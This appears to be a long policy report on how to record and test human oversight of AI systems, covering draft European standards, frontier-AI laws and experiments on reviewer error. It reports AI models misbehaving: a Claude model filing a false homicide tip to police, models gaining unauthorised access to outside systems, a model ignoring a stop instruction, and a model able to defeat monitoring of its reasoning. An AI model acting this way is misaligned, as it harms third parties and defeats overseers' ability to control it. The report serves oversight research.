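Only the part on remote biometric identification has a separate clause about people, clause 5.6.5, "Natural persons involved in review". The headings in that part match the four items that Article 12(3) of the Act requires in biometric logs. This structure supports the narrower reading of Article 12, under which other high-risk systems need not record who checked an output. For the stadium that uses facial recognition, an auditor should check whether clause 5.6.5 also requires the time of each review and each reviewer's conclusion, since the Act requires neither.

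### Oversight measures in prEN 18229-3

VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (February 2026) described a single planned European standard covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By that summer, human oversight had its own document, prEN 18229-3. The AI Act separates the subjects in the same way. With this separation, the people drafting the parts on logging and oversight may each assume that the other part covers records of what overseers do.

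According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. In the loan case, this means the provider more than the bank. The bank would encounter most of the requirements indirectly, through the software's design and instructions.

The contents page that DIN publishes lists three categories of oversight measure. Each would need a different kind of record, and a log that contained only interventions would miss something important in every category:

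| Measure | Example | What a record would need | What a log of interventions would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective review | A manager checks a sample of last week's refusals | Cases checked, findings, corrections | Checks that found nothing wrong |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The software flags an unusual score and an officer responds | Alert, recipient, response, times | Alerts that nobody answered |
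| Continuous monitoring | An operator watches the cranes | Who watched, when, and on what display | A careful shift with nothing to correct |

Continuous monitoring is the hardest kind of oversight to prove from records, because if nothing happens during a shift, the log looks the same whether the operator was watching or asleep. The loan officer's work does not fit easily into any of the categories, because she approves each refusal before it takes effect, without waiting for an alert or watching the system continuously.

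Clause 5.7 sets functional requirements for interventions, with separate subclauses on disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and bringing the system to a safe state. In ordinary usage, an officer disregards a recommendation by deciding without it, overrides it by entering a different decision, and reverses it by undoing a refusal that has already taken effect.

These distinctions are finer than a single "user override event" and would make good event types for a log. They would have made the override rates of Northbank and Southbank easier to compare. But neither confirmations nor applications that officers send back for more information clearly belong under any of the four headings.

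Like Article 14, a functional requirement concerns what the system lets a person do, so a provider could meet it without recording any override. The contents page alone doesn't show whether clause 5.7.3 requires a log entry for each override, so an auditor with the full draft should check that clause first. A rule on logging disregarded outputs would be harder to write, because an officer who ignores a recommendation may do nothing that software can detect.

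### Authority, time and automation bias at the design stage

Some headings in prEN 18229-3 closely match the investigator's questions. The clause on risk management covers the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, and the review of oversight assignments. Another clause covers support for interpreting the system's output. The draft therefore addresses time, authority and information, but as matters for the provider to consider when designing or reviewing oversight arrangements.

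Documents from that stage could still make a bare log more useful. Suppose the provider worked out that an officer needs at least three minutes to assess a typical refusal and stated this in its technical documentation. The investigator could then compare the twelve seconds on application 4711 with the provider's own figure, which would carry more weight than Janssen's general presumption of 60 seconds.

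The draft also has a clause on systems for which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. If a provider documented that nobody could step in before an output took effect, an investigator could answer "no" to Janssen's question about intervention in every case without a log.

The draft has two subclauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. A provider could use AESIA's forced-error method for the tests. But the draft mainly addresses providers, so the people tested might not be the bank's own staff. The headings also don't connect the test results to later decisions.

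The final clause of prEN 18229-3 covers the instructions for use and the technical documentation. Earlier headings mention documentation of the measures the provider selects and those the deployer must implement. These documents would help the investigator learn how oversight was supposed to work. Only the heading on documentation for biometric systems might refer to a record of each action taken while the system is in use.

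The rules on remote biometric identification are the most detailed. They cover technical means of preventing unreviewed identifications, the review process and interface, the reviewers' independence and competence, and documentation. A well-designed system could provide the evidence of separate checks that the stadium's log lacked. If the software withheld each match until both reviewers had answered, and hid each reviewer's answer from the other, two names in the log would be strong evidence of two separate reviews. The stadium would also have to show that the software worked this way on the day in question.

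A bank could use the same method for refusals, with software that holds back each one until an officer with a current assignment has opened the file and entered a reason. The draft's headings mention technically preventing unreviewed outputs only for biometric systems, so the bank would be doing this by choice.

### ISO/IEC 42105

ISO/IEC 42105, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), builds on TS 8200 and applies to all types of organisation, so it would cover the bank as well as the provider. Its scope includes both human control and monitoring under "human oversight", whereas Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight. The German comment period on the ISO draft ended on 16 February 2026.

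*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) names ISO/IEC 42105 and the European trustworthiness framework as texts under development to guide compliance tests. ISO/IEC 42105 could be useful for this, especially if it gives examples of good records. But because it is guidance, a bank could ignore its recommendations on records unless a law, a contract or the bank's own procedures made them binding.

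### How far the drafts answer Janssen's claim

Janssen claims that no current framework, by itself, produces an adequate record. The drafts qualify this claim but do not refute it. They do count against the broader claim that no framework represents oversight actions at all. ISO/IEC 24970 names an override as a type of event, treats human oversight as a reason for logging, and defines taking over and releasing control. That is more than the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST framework provides.

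The gap lies in what accompanies the event type:

| What the record should show | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 | prEN 18229-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | "User override event", as an example | No human action among the examples | Functions to disregard, override, reverse and reach a safe state |
| Who acted | Source identifier; user ID where privacy permits | Reviewers, for biometric systems | Designated persons |
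| Authority at that moment | Assumed in the definition of a controller | No heading | Review of assignments |
| Information seen | Payload can hold inputs and outputs, but not specifically the screen | No heading | Support for interpreting outputs |
| Time available | Timestamps, without a rule on when the output took effect | No heading | Reaction timeframe |

The first two rows describe an action and the person who took it. ISO/IEC 24970 offers a reasonable way to record both for an override. The other three rows concern whether the person was in a position to supervise. For these, the drafts make an assumption in a definition, leave the contents of the payload open, or leave the task to the system's designers.

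The final texts could change this assessment. It would be wrong about the finding on human intervention if clause 8.1 of the published ISO/IEC 24970 required every record of a review to include a link to the overseer's current assignment, the options on the screen, and the times at which the output appeared and took effect. Listing the same fields in Annex A would not be enough, because organisations could leave them out. A rule limited to overrides would not be enough either, because it would not apply to the officer who confirmed the refusal of application 4711.

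A provider that wants its log to answer the investigator's questions therefore still has to design most of the fields itself.

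## What frontier AI developers must show and do show

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, also use them heavily, as agents that write code, run experiments and test other models. An engineer who supervises such an agent does much the same job as the loan officer, except that there is usually no applicant who might complain and start an investigation. Outsiders learn about the engineer's work only from what the company publishes, reports to an authority or shows to an auditor.

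Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and an EU code of practice, now cover what frontier AI developers disclose about dangerous capabilities and serious incidents. The main duties they set do not include recording what a person did to supervise a model inside the company.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers: publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. According to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley,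 the assessments cover risk from the developer's internal use of its models, and the state receives only a summary of each.

The published framework must also cover the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight mechanisms. A developer could write that an engineer approves every agent's access to its training computers. A regulator could not tell from that policy and the risk summary whether an engineer had approved any particular request.

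SB 53 gives developers a reason to keep such records. According to the law firm ZwillGen, large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. A developer that promised an approval for every request might have to show that it kept that promise. The incentive is weaker if the framework promises only "appropriate human oversight", because a claim to have provided it is hard to prove false.

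Developers can wait to publish the required report on a new model until they are about to give third parties access to it. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated Anthropic for 11 weeks and found that unreleased models had caused the recent acceleration of the company's research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Staff could therefore use a model for months before the public had a report on it.

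An incident report must include the incident's date, its nature and whether it was associated with the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025); the statute specifies internal use. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. The law therefore covers failures of supervision, but a developer could describe one fully without identifying who was supervising.

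### New York, Illinois and the EU code of practice

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (*New York RAISE Act*, The Paypers, November 2026). The shorter deadline will get reports to the state sooner, but it won't add to what a developer recorded at the time.

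Illinois's SB 315 may produce better evidence. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can ask for records that a company would never publish. But if auditors mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, the result will depend on how much the developer committed to in that framework, as it did for the bank whose procedure required only a click.

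The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models. The chapter uses "oversight" mainly to mean a board committee or similar body supervising how the company manages risk, rather than an engineer watching an agent.

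The chapter's rules on serious incidents come closer. An incident report should describe the chain of events and, as far as possible, the causes, including any failure of the company's safeguards. If one safeguard was an engineer's approval and the engineer approved a harmful action without reading it, the report should include that. But the company would write the report after the harm, from whatever records it had.

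| Rules | Published | Reported to authorities | Independent audit | Record of each oversight action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework; report on each new model before release | Summaries of internal-use risk; incidents within 15 days of discovery, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury | Not required | Not required |
| RAISE Act | Framework | Incidents within 72 hours | Not required | Not required |
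| SB 315 | Framework | Incidents | Annual, from 2028 | Only if the audit leads the developer to keep one |
| EU code | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where necessary | Framework, model reports and serious incidents | External evaluation of models in some cases | Only as part of explaining an incident |

### Company certificates

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that an accredited certifier had certified its AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate covers how the company manages AI, including its policies, testing, monitoring and allocation of responsibilities. As with the two banks, it does not show which records the company chose to keep of its overseers' work.

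Other companies hold certificates for particular products. Amazon Web Services announced one in 2024 for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models. Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. These certificates cover products sold to customers, so they may not cover an agent that writes research code for the company's own staff. It therefore helps to check a certificate's scope before relying on it as evidence of internal supervision.

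### The false tip in Philadelphia

Eighteen months after Anthropic's announcement, one of its models sent the police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and several other unintended actions by Claude models, some of them on US government websites. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. The tip is unusually well documented because the police published their own account.

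On 18 July 2026, an automated process had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that at 11:27 p.m. the model submitted a message from a supposed witness who recalled someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank.

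The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that Anthropic also ended the automated process and added a validation step for future tests. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the police's own dates, the delay was 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

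A reporting deadline like California's would not have shortened those 72 days, because it starts only when the developer discovers an incident. The tip also injured nobody and probably falls outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

Anthropic's transcript of the model's run and the tip stored by the police website made it possible to reconstruct the event. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that the police knew nothing about the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and that they then found it in the site's records, marked as spam. Because separate organisations kept the two records, each can be used to check the other.

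The website's record cannot show the model's intent, so Anthropic had to judge it from the transcript. The company concluded that Claude seemed to be creating example content and was not trying to deceive anyone, though it said its view might change. Such judgements are harder when a model can disguise its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a review of Google DeepMind's safety documents, says that DeepMind's Argon model can often defeat monitoring of its written reasoning when motivated to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

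The accounts of the case contain much less information about who was supervising. The police chronology describes an automated process running on 18 July and mentions no person until 28 September. Someone at Anthropic presumably wrote the instructions and approved a test on live websites, and both acts would count as control in Manheim and Homewood's sense. The police and press accounts do not identify those people or mention anyone assigned to watch the run.

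An investigator could therefore establish what the model did, but not whether a person could have intervened. For that, the investigator would need a record of who was on duty, whether the software alerted anyone, and whether the form could have waited for approval. If nobody was on duty, recording that fact would have been enough to answer the question.

The instructions were also a poor substitute for a person who could block the submission. In another test, according to Search Engine Journal, the same model was told to stop before the final step of a form but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page.

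### Transcripts that nobody has read

A company can keep a complete record of an incident for months without knowing that it happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the search missed and that staff identified in August while assembling material for METR.

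Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

In much of this work, one AI system supervised another. To show what people contributed, Anthropic would need to record who chose the search criteria, how many of Claude's judgements a person checked, and how many of those were wrong.

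Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The alert would be a good start to an oversight record if the company also recorded how the human responded.

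The classifier might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because that test used live websites by design and the model only filled in an ordinary form. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such submissions without relying on anyone to notice them.

### Google DeepMind's 88 percent

Companies also publish figures on how much work their staff still do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research "but humans remain involved", and reports that about 88 percent of code changes needed a human to steer or contribute.

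The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that AI writes more than 75 percent of Google's production code. It also reports that the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that staff delegated entirely to an agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September.

Since 88 and 11.9 add up to almost exactly 100, the company probably got the 88 percent by subtracting the share of changes that an agent had made alone. If so, it assumed some human part in the remaining changes rather than counting acts of supervision.

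The same article reports that a person checks every change before release. If so, people review 100 percent of changes, and the 88 percent measures something else. Review arguably matters most for the other 12 percent, because no person has worked on that code before the review.

Four invented changes show how far the figure can diverge from oversight:

| What the person did | Part of the 88 percent? | Oversight? |
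|---|---|---|
| Wrote half the code and let an agent finish it | Yes | Not necessarily; this may be ordinary joint work |
| Typed "continue" when the agent paused | Probably | Barely |
| Noticed that the agent had switched off a security test, and restored it | Yes | Yes |
| Delegated the whole task, then studied the result for an hour before approving it | No | Yes |

Before the figure could serve as evidence of oversight, each counted case would have to record:

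- the change, and the exact version that the person saw, since an agent may revise its code after an approval
- the person, and their authority over that part of the code at the time
- the type of action, with writing code kept separate from approving, rejecting or reversing it
- the information the person had, such as test results or the agent's description of its work
- the time of the action, and the time the change took effect
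- whether the person could have blocked the change, and what happened to it

The company would also have to define which changes count toward the total. Suppose reviewers reject 50 of 1,000 proposed changes. If the company counts only changes that reach production, it leaves out those 50 rejections, which are the clearest cases of oversight.

Trends are also hard to interpret. If the 88 percent is a remainder, the same figure was 92.5 percent in April. The fall could mean that agents needed less help, or that engineers had become more willing to leave them alone.

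OpenAI's *Research acceleration* has a similar limitation. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and concludes that humans are still central to AI development. It also wants the law to require companies to report indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development. Success rates show how much agents can do alone, which helps a regulator judge where supervision is becoming harder. The agents' success rate at monitoring training runs was 79 percent, but if OpenAI gives them that work, a regulator would need separate records to find out whether a person checks what they report.

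## How to show that oversight worked

A record that someone checked an agent's work or a loan refusal does not show that they checked it well. Suppose an officer at Southbank handles 1,000 recommended refusals in a month. For each one, the bank's software records information on all five of the investigator's questions, along with the time the refusal took effect. The officer opens every file, reads none and clicks "confirm" on each. All 1,000 records are complete and accurate, but if 50 of the recommendations were wrong, she prevented none of those errors and the bank refused 50 people who should have had a loan.

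### Approval without oversight

The officer is rubber-stamping, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* helps to explain why this can leave complete records. It compares a person in an automated process to a gate if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and to a switch if the process runs by itself but they can stop or change it. The officer is a gate because no refusal goes out until she clicks, so the software records an approval for every refusal, whether or not she has read the file.

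She is therefore part of the decision chain but provides no oversight. The paper's definition requires an overseer to be prepared to monitor the system and able to intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A port operator who rightly leaves the cranes alone all day could meet that definition, because she would have stopped a dangerous movement if one had occurred.

One person can be both gate and overseer, but the paper warns that people who run a process find it harder to judge it critically. It suggests adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions. At Southbank, this could be a credit manager who does not confirm refusals herself.

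A reviewer may also rubber-stamp only some cases. The ICO found that most employers who use automated recruitment tools believed that their managers made the decisions. But the hiring manager in its case study, who was trained to review every score, concentrates on candidates marked "green", reviews some of the "amber" ones and only glances at the "red" ones. An investigator who averaged review times over all candidates could miss how little attention the low-scoring ones get, so it makes sense to examine those separately.

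### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
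- **Self-control:** the overseer can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A record can therefore name an overseer who had no way of knowing that the system was wrong and so does not deserve the blame.

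A log can provide some evidence on the first three conditions, but each also needs evidence from elsewhere:

| Condition | In the log | In other records | From a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Options on the screen; time the refusal took effect | Written authority; what happened after earlier overrides | Whether an override really stops a refusal |
| Epistemic access | Documents and explanations on display | Training and lending experience | Whether the officer recognises a wrong recommendation |
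| Self-control | Number of cases since her last break | Rotas, staffing and caseloads | Whether she catches fewer errors late in a shift |
| Fitting intentions | Very little | Targets, bonuses and conflicting duties | How she acts when she cannot tell which cases are tests |

Causal power can be hard to record, even though it looks like the easiest. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the overseer influence. A stop button may be broken, or an organisation may routinely ignore what the overseer does. If head office reinstated every refusal that an officer had overridden, her log would still show successful overrides. The bank would have to follow those applications to their final outcome to discover that she had no power.

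Training records are weak evidence of epistemic access. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent. Experience helped, but proof that a hospital's overseers are highly qualified would not show that they can catch the system's errors. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not predict error rates in a real clinic.

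An overseer's self-control can fail through no fault of their own. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who supervises a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. Workload records help in assessing this risk, and in *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit, the ICO asks organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload.

Intentions are the hardest to document. A bonus scheme that rewards fast approvals is a warning sign, but some officers will read every file anyway. Record-keeping can also affect intentions. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a wrong output stand if they doubt they can justify overriding it.

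### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an independent panel later identifies those 50. Reviewer A overrides 50 recommendations, 40 of which are wrong. Reviewer B overrides 50 at random. Since 5 percent of all recommendations are wrong, B catches 2.5 errors on average.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
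|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 40 of 50 (80%) | 2.5 of 50 (5%) |
| Wrong recommendations missed | 10 | 47.5 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 10 | 47.5 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 20 | 95 |

The last row assumes that each recommendation is either to lend or to refuse, so overriding a right one produces a wrong decision. Without a reviewer, the bank would have made 50 wrong decisions. A reduces that number to 20 and B nearly doubles it, but a report of override rates alone would show no difference between them.

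The reason is that an override rate combines three quantities:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × o

Here e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c is the share of wrong ones that the reviewer overrides, and o is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. The overall override rate is 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.0105 for A and 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05 for B. Both come to 0.05. A bank that knows only the overall rate cannot work out c, which matters most to the people it wrongly refused.

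Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong and intervene once they have enough evidence. Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how much evidence they require before acting. The usual measure of the first is d′ = z(c) − z(o), where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A scores about 3.1, while B scores 0 because B is as likely to override a right recommendation as a wrong one.

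The amount of evidence people require can also change without anyone noticing. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that participants were cautious when they worked without AI recommendations, but that recommendations led them to require less evidence. Expertise made people better at telling cases apart but did not prevent the change. Measures of performance or of reliance on the AI would not have detected this shift.

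Real override rates are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of its proposed plans. The 97 percent may well be due to "approval fatigue", which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve.

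### Experiments on people supervising AI

Researchers can measure how many errors people catch by deciding in advance which outputs will be wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers told participants in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

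Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking overseers whether they were sure would therefore have been a poor way to find the errors.

Most participants did more than click "approve". Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each review got:

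| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Task with a silent defect | 71 |
| Some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| A check aimed at a risk in this particular task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Participant recognised the defect | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. A log of "additional checks performed" would make oversight look diligent in 65 of 71 cases, more than twice the number of defects participants fixed.

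A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 such defects when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so this is a weak result. If it holds up, an overseer of a reliable system will tend to be least careful after a long run of correct outputs.

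The participants were aged 19 to 35 and worked on small tasks in a laboratory. In a much larger experiment based on ordinary office work, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people in the US to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from ten tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half the participants only had to mark incorrect figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

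Having to enter a correction made people override less. They accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer right ones, so accuracy stayed about the same, at 68 percent with the extra step and 66 percent without it. That gap disappeared in the fuller statistical model. This fits the concern of Sterz and colleagues about override reports. The ICO's toolkit recommends logging each override with the reasons for it. Such logs are useful evidence, but if a bank asks officers for a reason only when they disagree with the system, agreeing becomes easier than disagreeing. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that difference, though officers would have to type more.

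Beck and colleagues also offered half the participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which had no clear effect. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Results like these do not transfer easily from one workplace to another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. A bank therefore cannot cite a study of programmers, whatever its results, as evidence about its loan officers.

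### What review time can show

Review time is convenient evidence because software already records it, and it is sometimes informative. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time may have gone to repairing the defect and testing the repair after they found it.

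Beck and colleagues found no such gap. Their participants spent an average of 55 seconds on a figure whether they judged it correctly or not. In the statistical model, people who took longer over the whole task were more accurate but also rejected more correct figures, so a slow reviewer may be careful or just unsure.

Very short and very long response times can each occur with good or poor oversight. Sterz and colleagues accept that someone who reflexively hits the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker can be an effective overseer. An officer who spends ten minutes on a refusal may be thinking hard or may be away from the desk. Counting clicks and keystrokes does not solve this, because a log shows the same gap whether someone is reading or absent. Participants who resolved a silent defect went without typing for 62 percent of the task, compared with 43 percent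 for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking.

A fixed minimum review time, such as Janssen's 60 seconds, can pick out reviews that deserve a closer look. It becomes less useful once officers know about it, because they can leave the file open for a minute and then click.

The choice of which interval to report also matters. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company ended the run two and a half hours after that. If the company reported only "time to human review", the figure would be three minutes, even though the agent might have kept working for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues propose adding up the time from action to flag, from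 flag to review, and from review to remedy.

### Planted-error tests

A planted-error test, such as AESIA's "forced error" method, repeats in a workplace what the researchers did in their experiments. The ICO's toolkit suggests a variant, "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

AESIA keeps its method out of live operation, but other sectors run such tests during normal work. Pistillo and colleagues cite US airport security, which projects images of fake weapons onto the screens of staff checking real bags, and clinical laboratories, which must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside those of real patients. A bank could add fictitious applicants to its officers' normal queue, provided that its software stops the decisions on these cases from taking effect and leaves them out of the lending statistics.

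Suppose a bank plants 20 unjustified refusals and its officers catch 16. The catch rate in the test is 80 percent, but the officers' true rate could be higher or lower, because 20 cases leave a lot to chance. A Wilson interval expresses this uncertainty. It contains every true rate t that is reasonably compatible with the observed rate p in n cases:

|p − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t) / n)

The number 1.96 gives an interval that will contain the true rate in about 95 percent of such tests. For 16 out of 20, the interval runs from about 58 to 92 percent, so the officers might be missing as few as one error in twelve or as many as two in five. For 160 out of 200, it narrows to about 74 to 85 percent. Even 20 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate of 84 percent.

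The result also helps estimate how many real errors the officers missed. Suppose they overrode 40 real recommendations that turned out to be wrong. If they catch 80 percent of errors, there were about 50 in total and they missed about 10. The ends of the interval give a range of about 4 to about 28 missed errors.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the choice of planted errors can matter more. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82 percent of wrong figures that came from slips such as swapped digits, but only 31 percent of those that came from conceptual errors, which they could recognise only by understanding the rules for the task. At those rates, the same reviewers would catch about 72 percent of the errors in a test with 16 slips and 4 conceptual errors, but about 41 percent in one with 4 slips and 16 conceptual errors. A bank could therefore raise its score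 by planting mostly slips, so an auditor should ask how the bank chose the errors and whether they resemble the mistakes its system makes.

The test also has to include correct outputs, since an officer who overrode everything would catch every planted error.

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind in 2026. It hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent (95 percent Wilson interval about 11.6 to 15.8 percent). The rejection rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more other requests.

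An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making that check the default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Even with these limitations, the result is strong evidence that a long list of approvals can reflect very little supervision. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result shows almost nothing about any individual tester.

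Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the staff at frontier AI companies who review what automated monitors flag. At Anthropic, monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. The company did not extensively evaluate this human step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers. Testing only the monitors could hide failures in human review. If monitors flagged 90 of 100 planted flaws and staff dismissed half of those as false alarms, 55 flaws would escape, but the company could still truthfully report that its monitors flagged 90.

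### Checklists and empirical tests

Regulators have to decide how much of this evidence to demand. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* compares two approaches, checklists and empirical tests of whether oversight works. Its sample checklist items come almost directly from Article 14 of the AI Act:

| Checklist item | What might earn a "yes" | What an empirical test could measure |
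|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows about the tendency to over-trust AI | A half-hour briefing | The share of planted errors the overseer accepts |
| The overseer has had training on the system's limits | A course certificate | Whether the overseer spots the errors this system tends to make |
| A stop button exists | A photograph of the screen | Whether the button works, and how quickly someone uses it |

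A checklist is cheap, and an auditor can use the same one in many organisations. Its main weakness is that an organisation can pass without its overseers catching anything. It is also hard to know where the list should end, because it could cover the skills an overseer needs, the maximum length of a shift and much else.

Empirical testing provides direct evidence but costs far more. An organisation might have overseers monitor the system for a set period, or compare several screen designs in a controlled experiment. It would need people who can design such studies and interpret the results, and it may have to repeat the studies when the software or the staff change. Results from one setting may not apply in another. Small companies would find such testing especially difficult.

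The paper suggests combining the two, for example by requiring an empirical test when a checklist does not produce a clear result. That rule would miss the officer who confirmed 1,000 refusals without reading them, because her bank could answer "yes" to every item and get a clear result. It would be safer to require regular small tests for any system that can do serious harm, and to use the checklist to find out why overseers missed errors. At three minutes per case, 20 planted refusals would take officers one hour to review, though preparing convincing ones would take much longer. The subclause on bias testing in prEN 18229-3 could lead more providers to run such tests.

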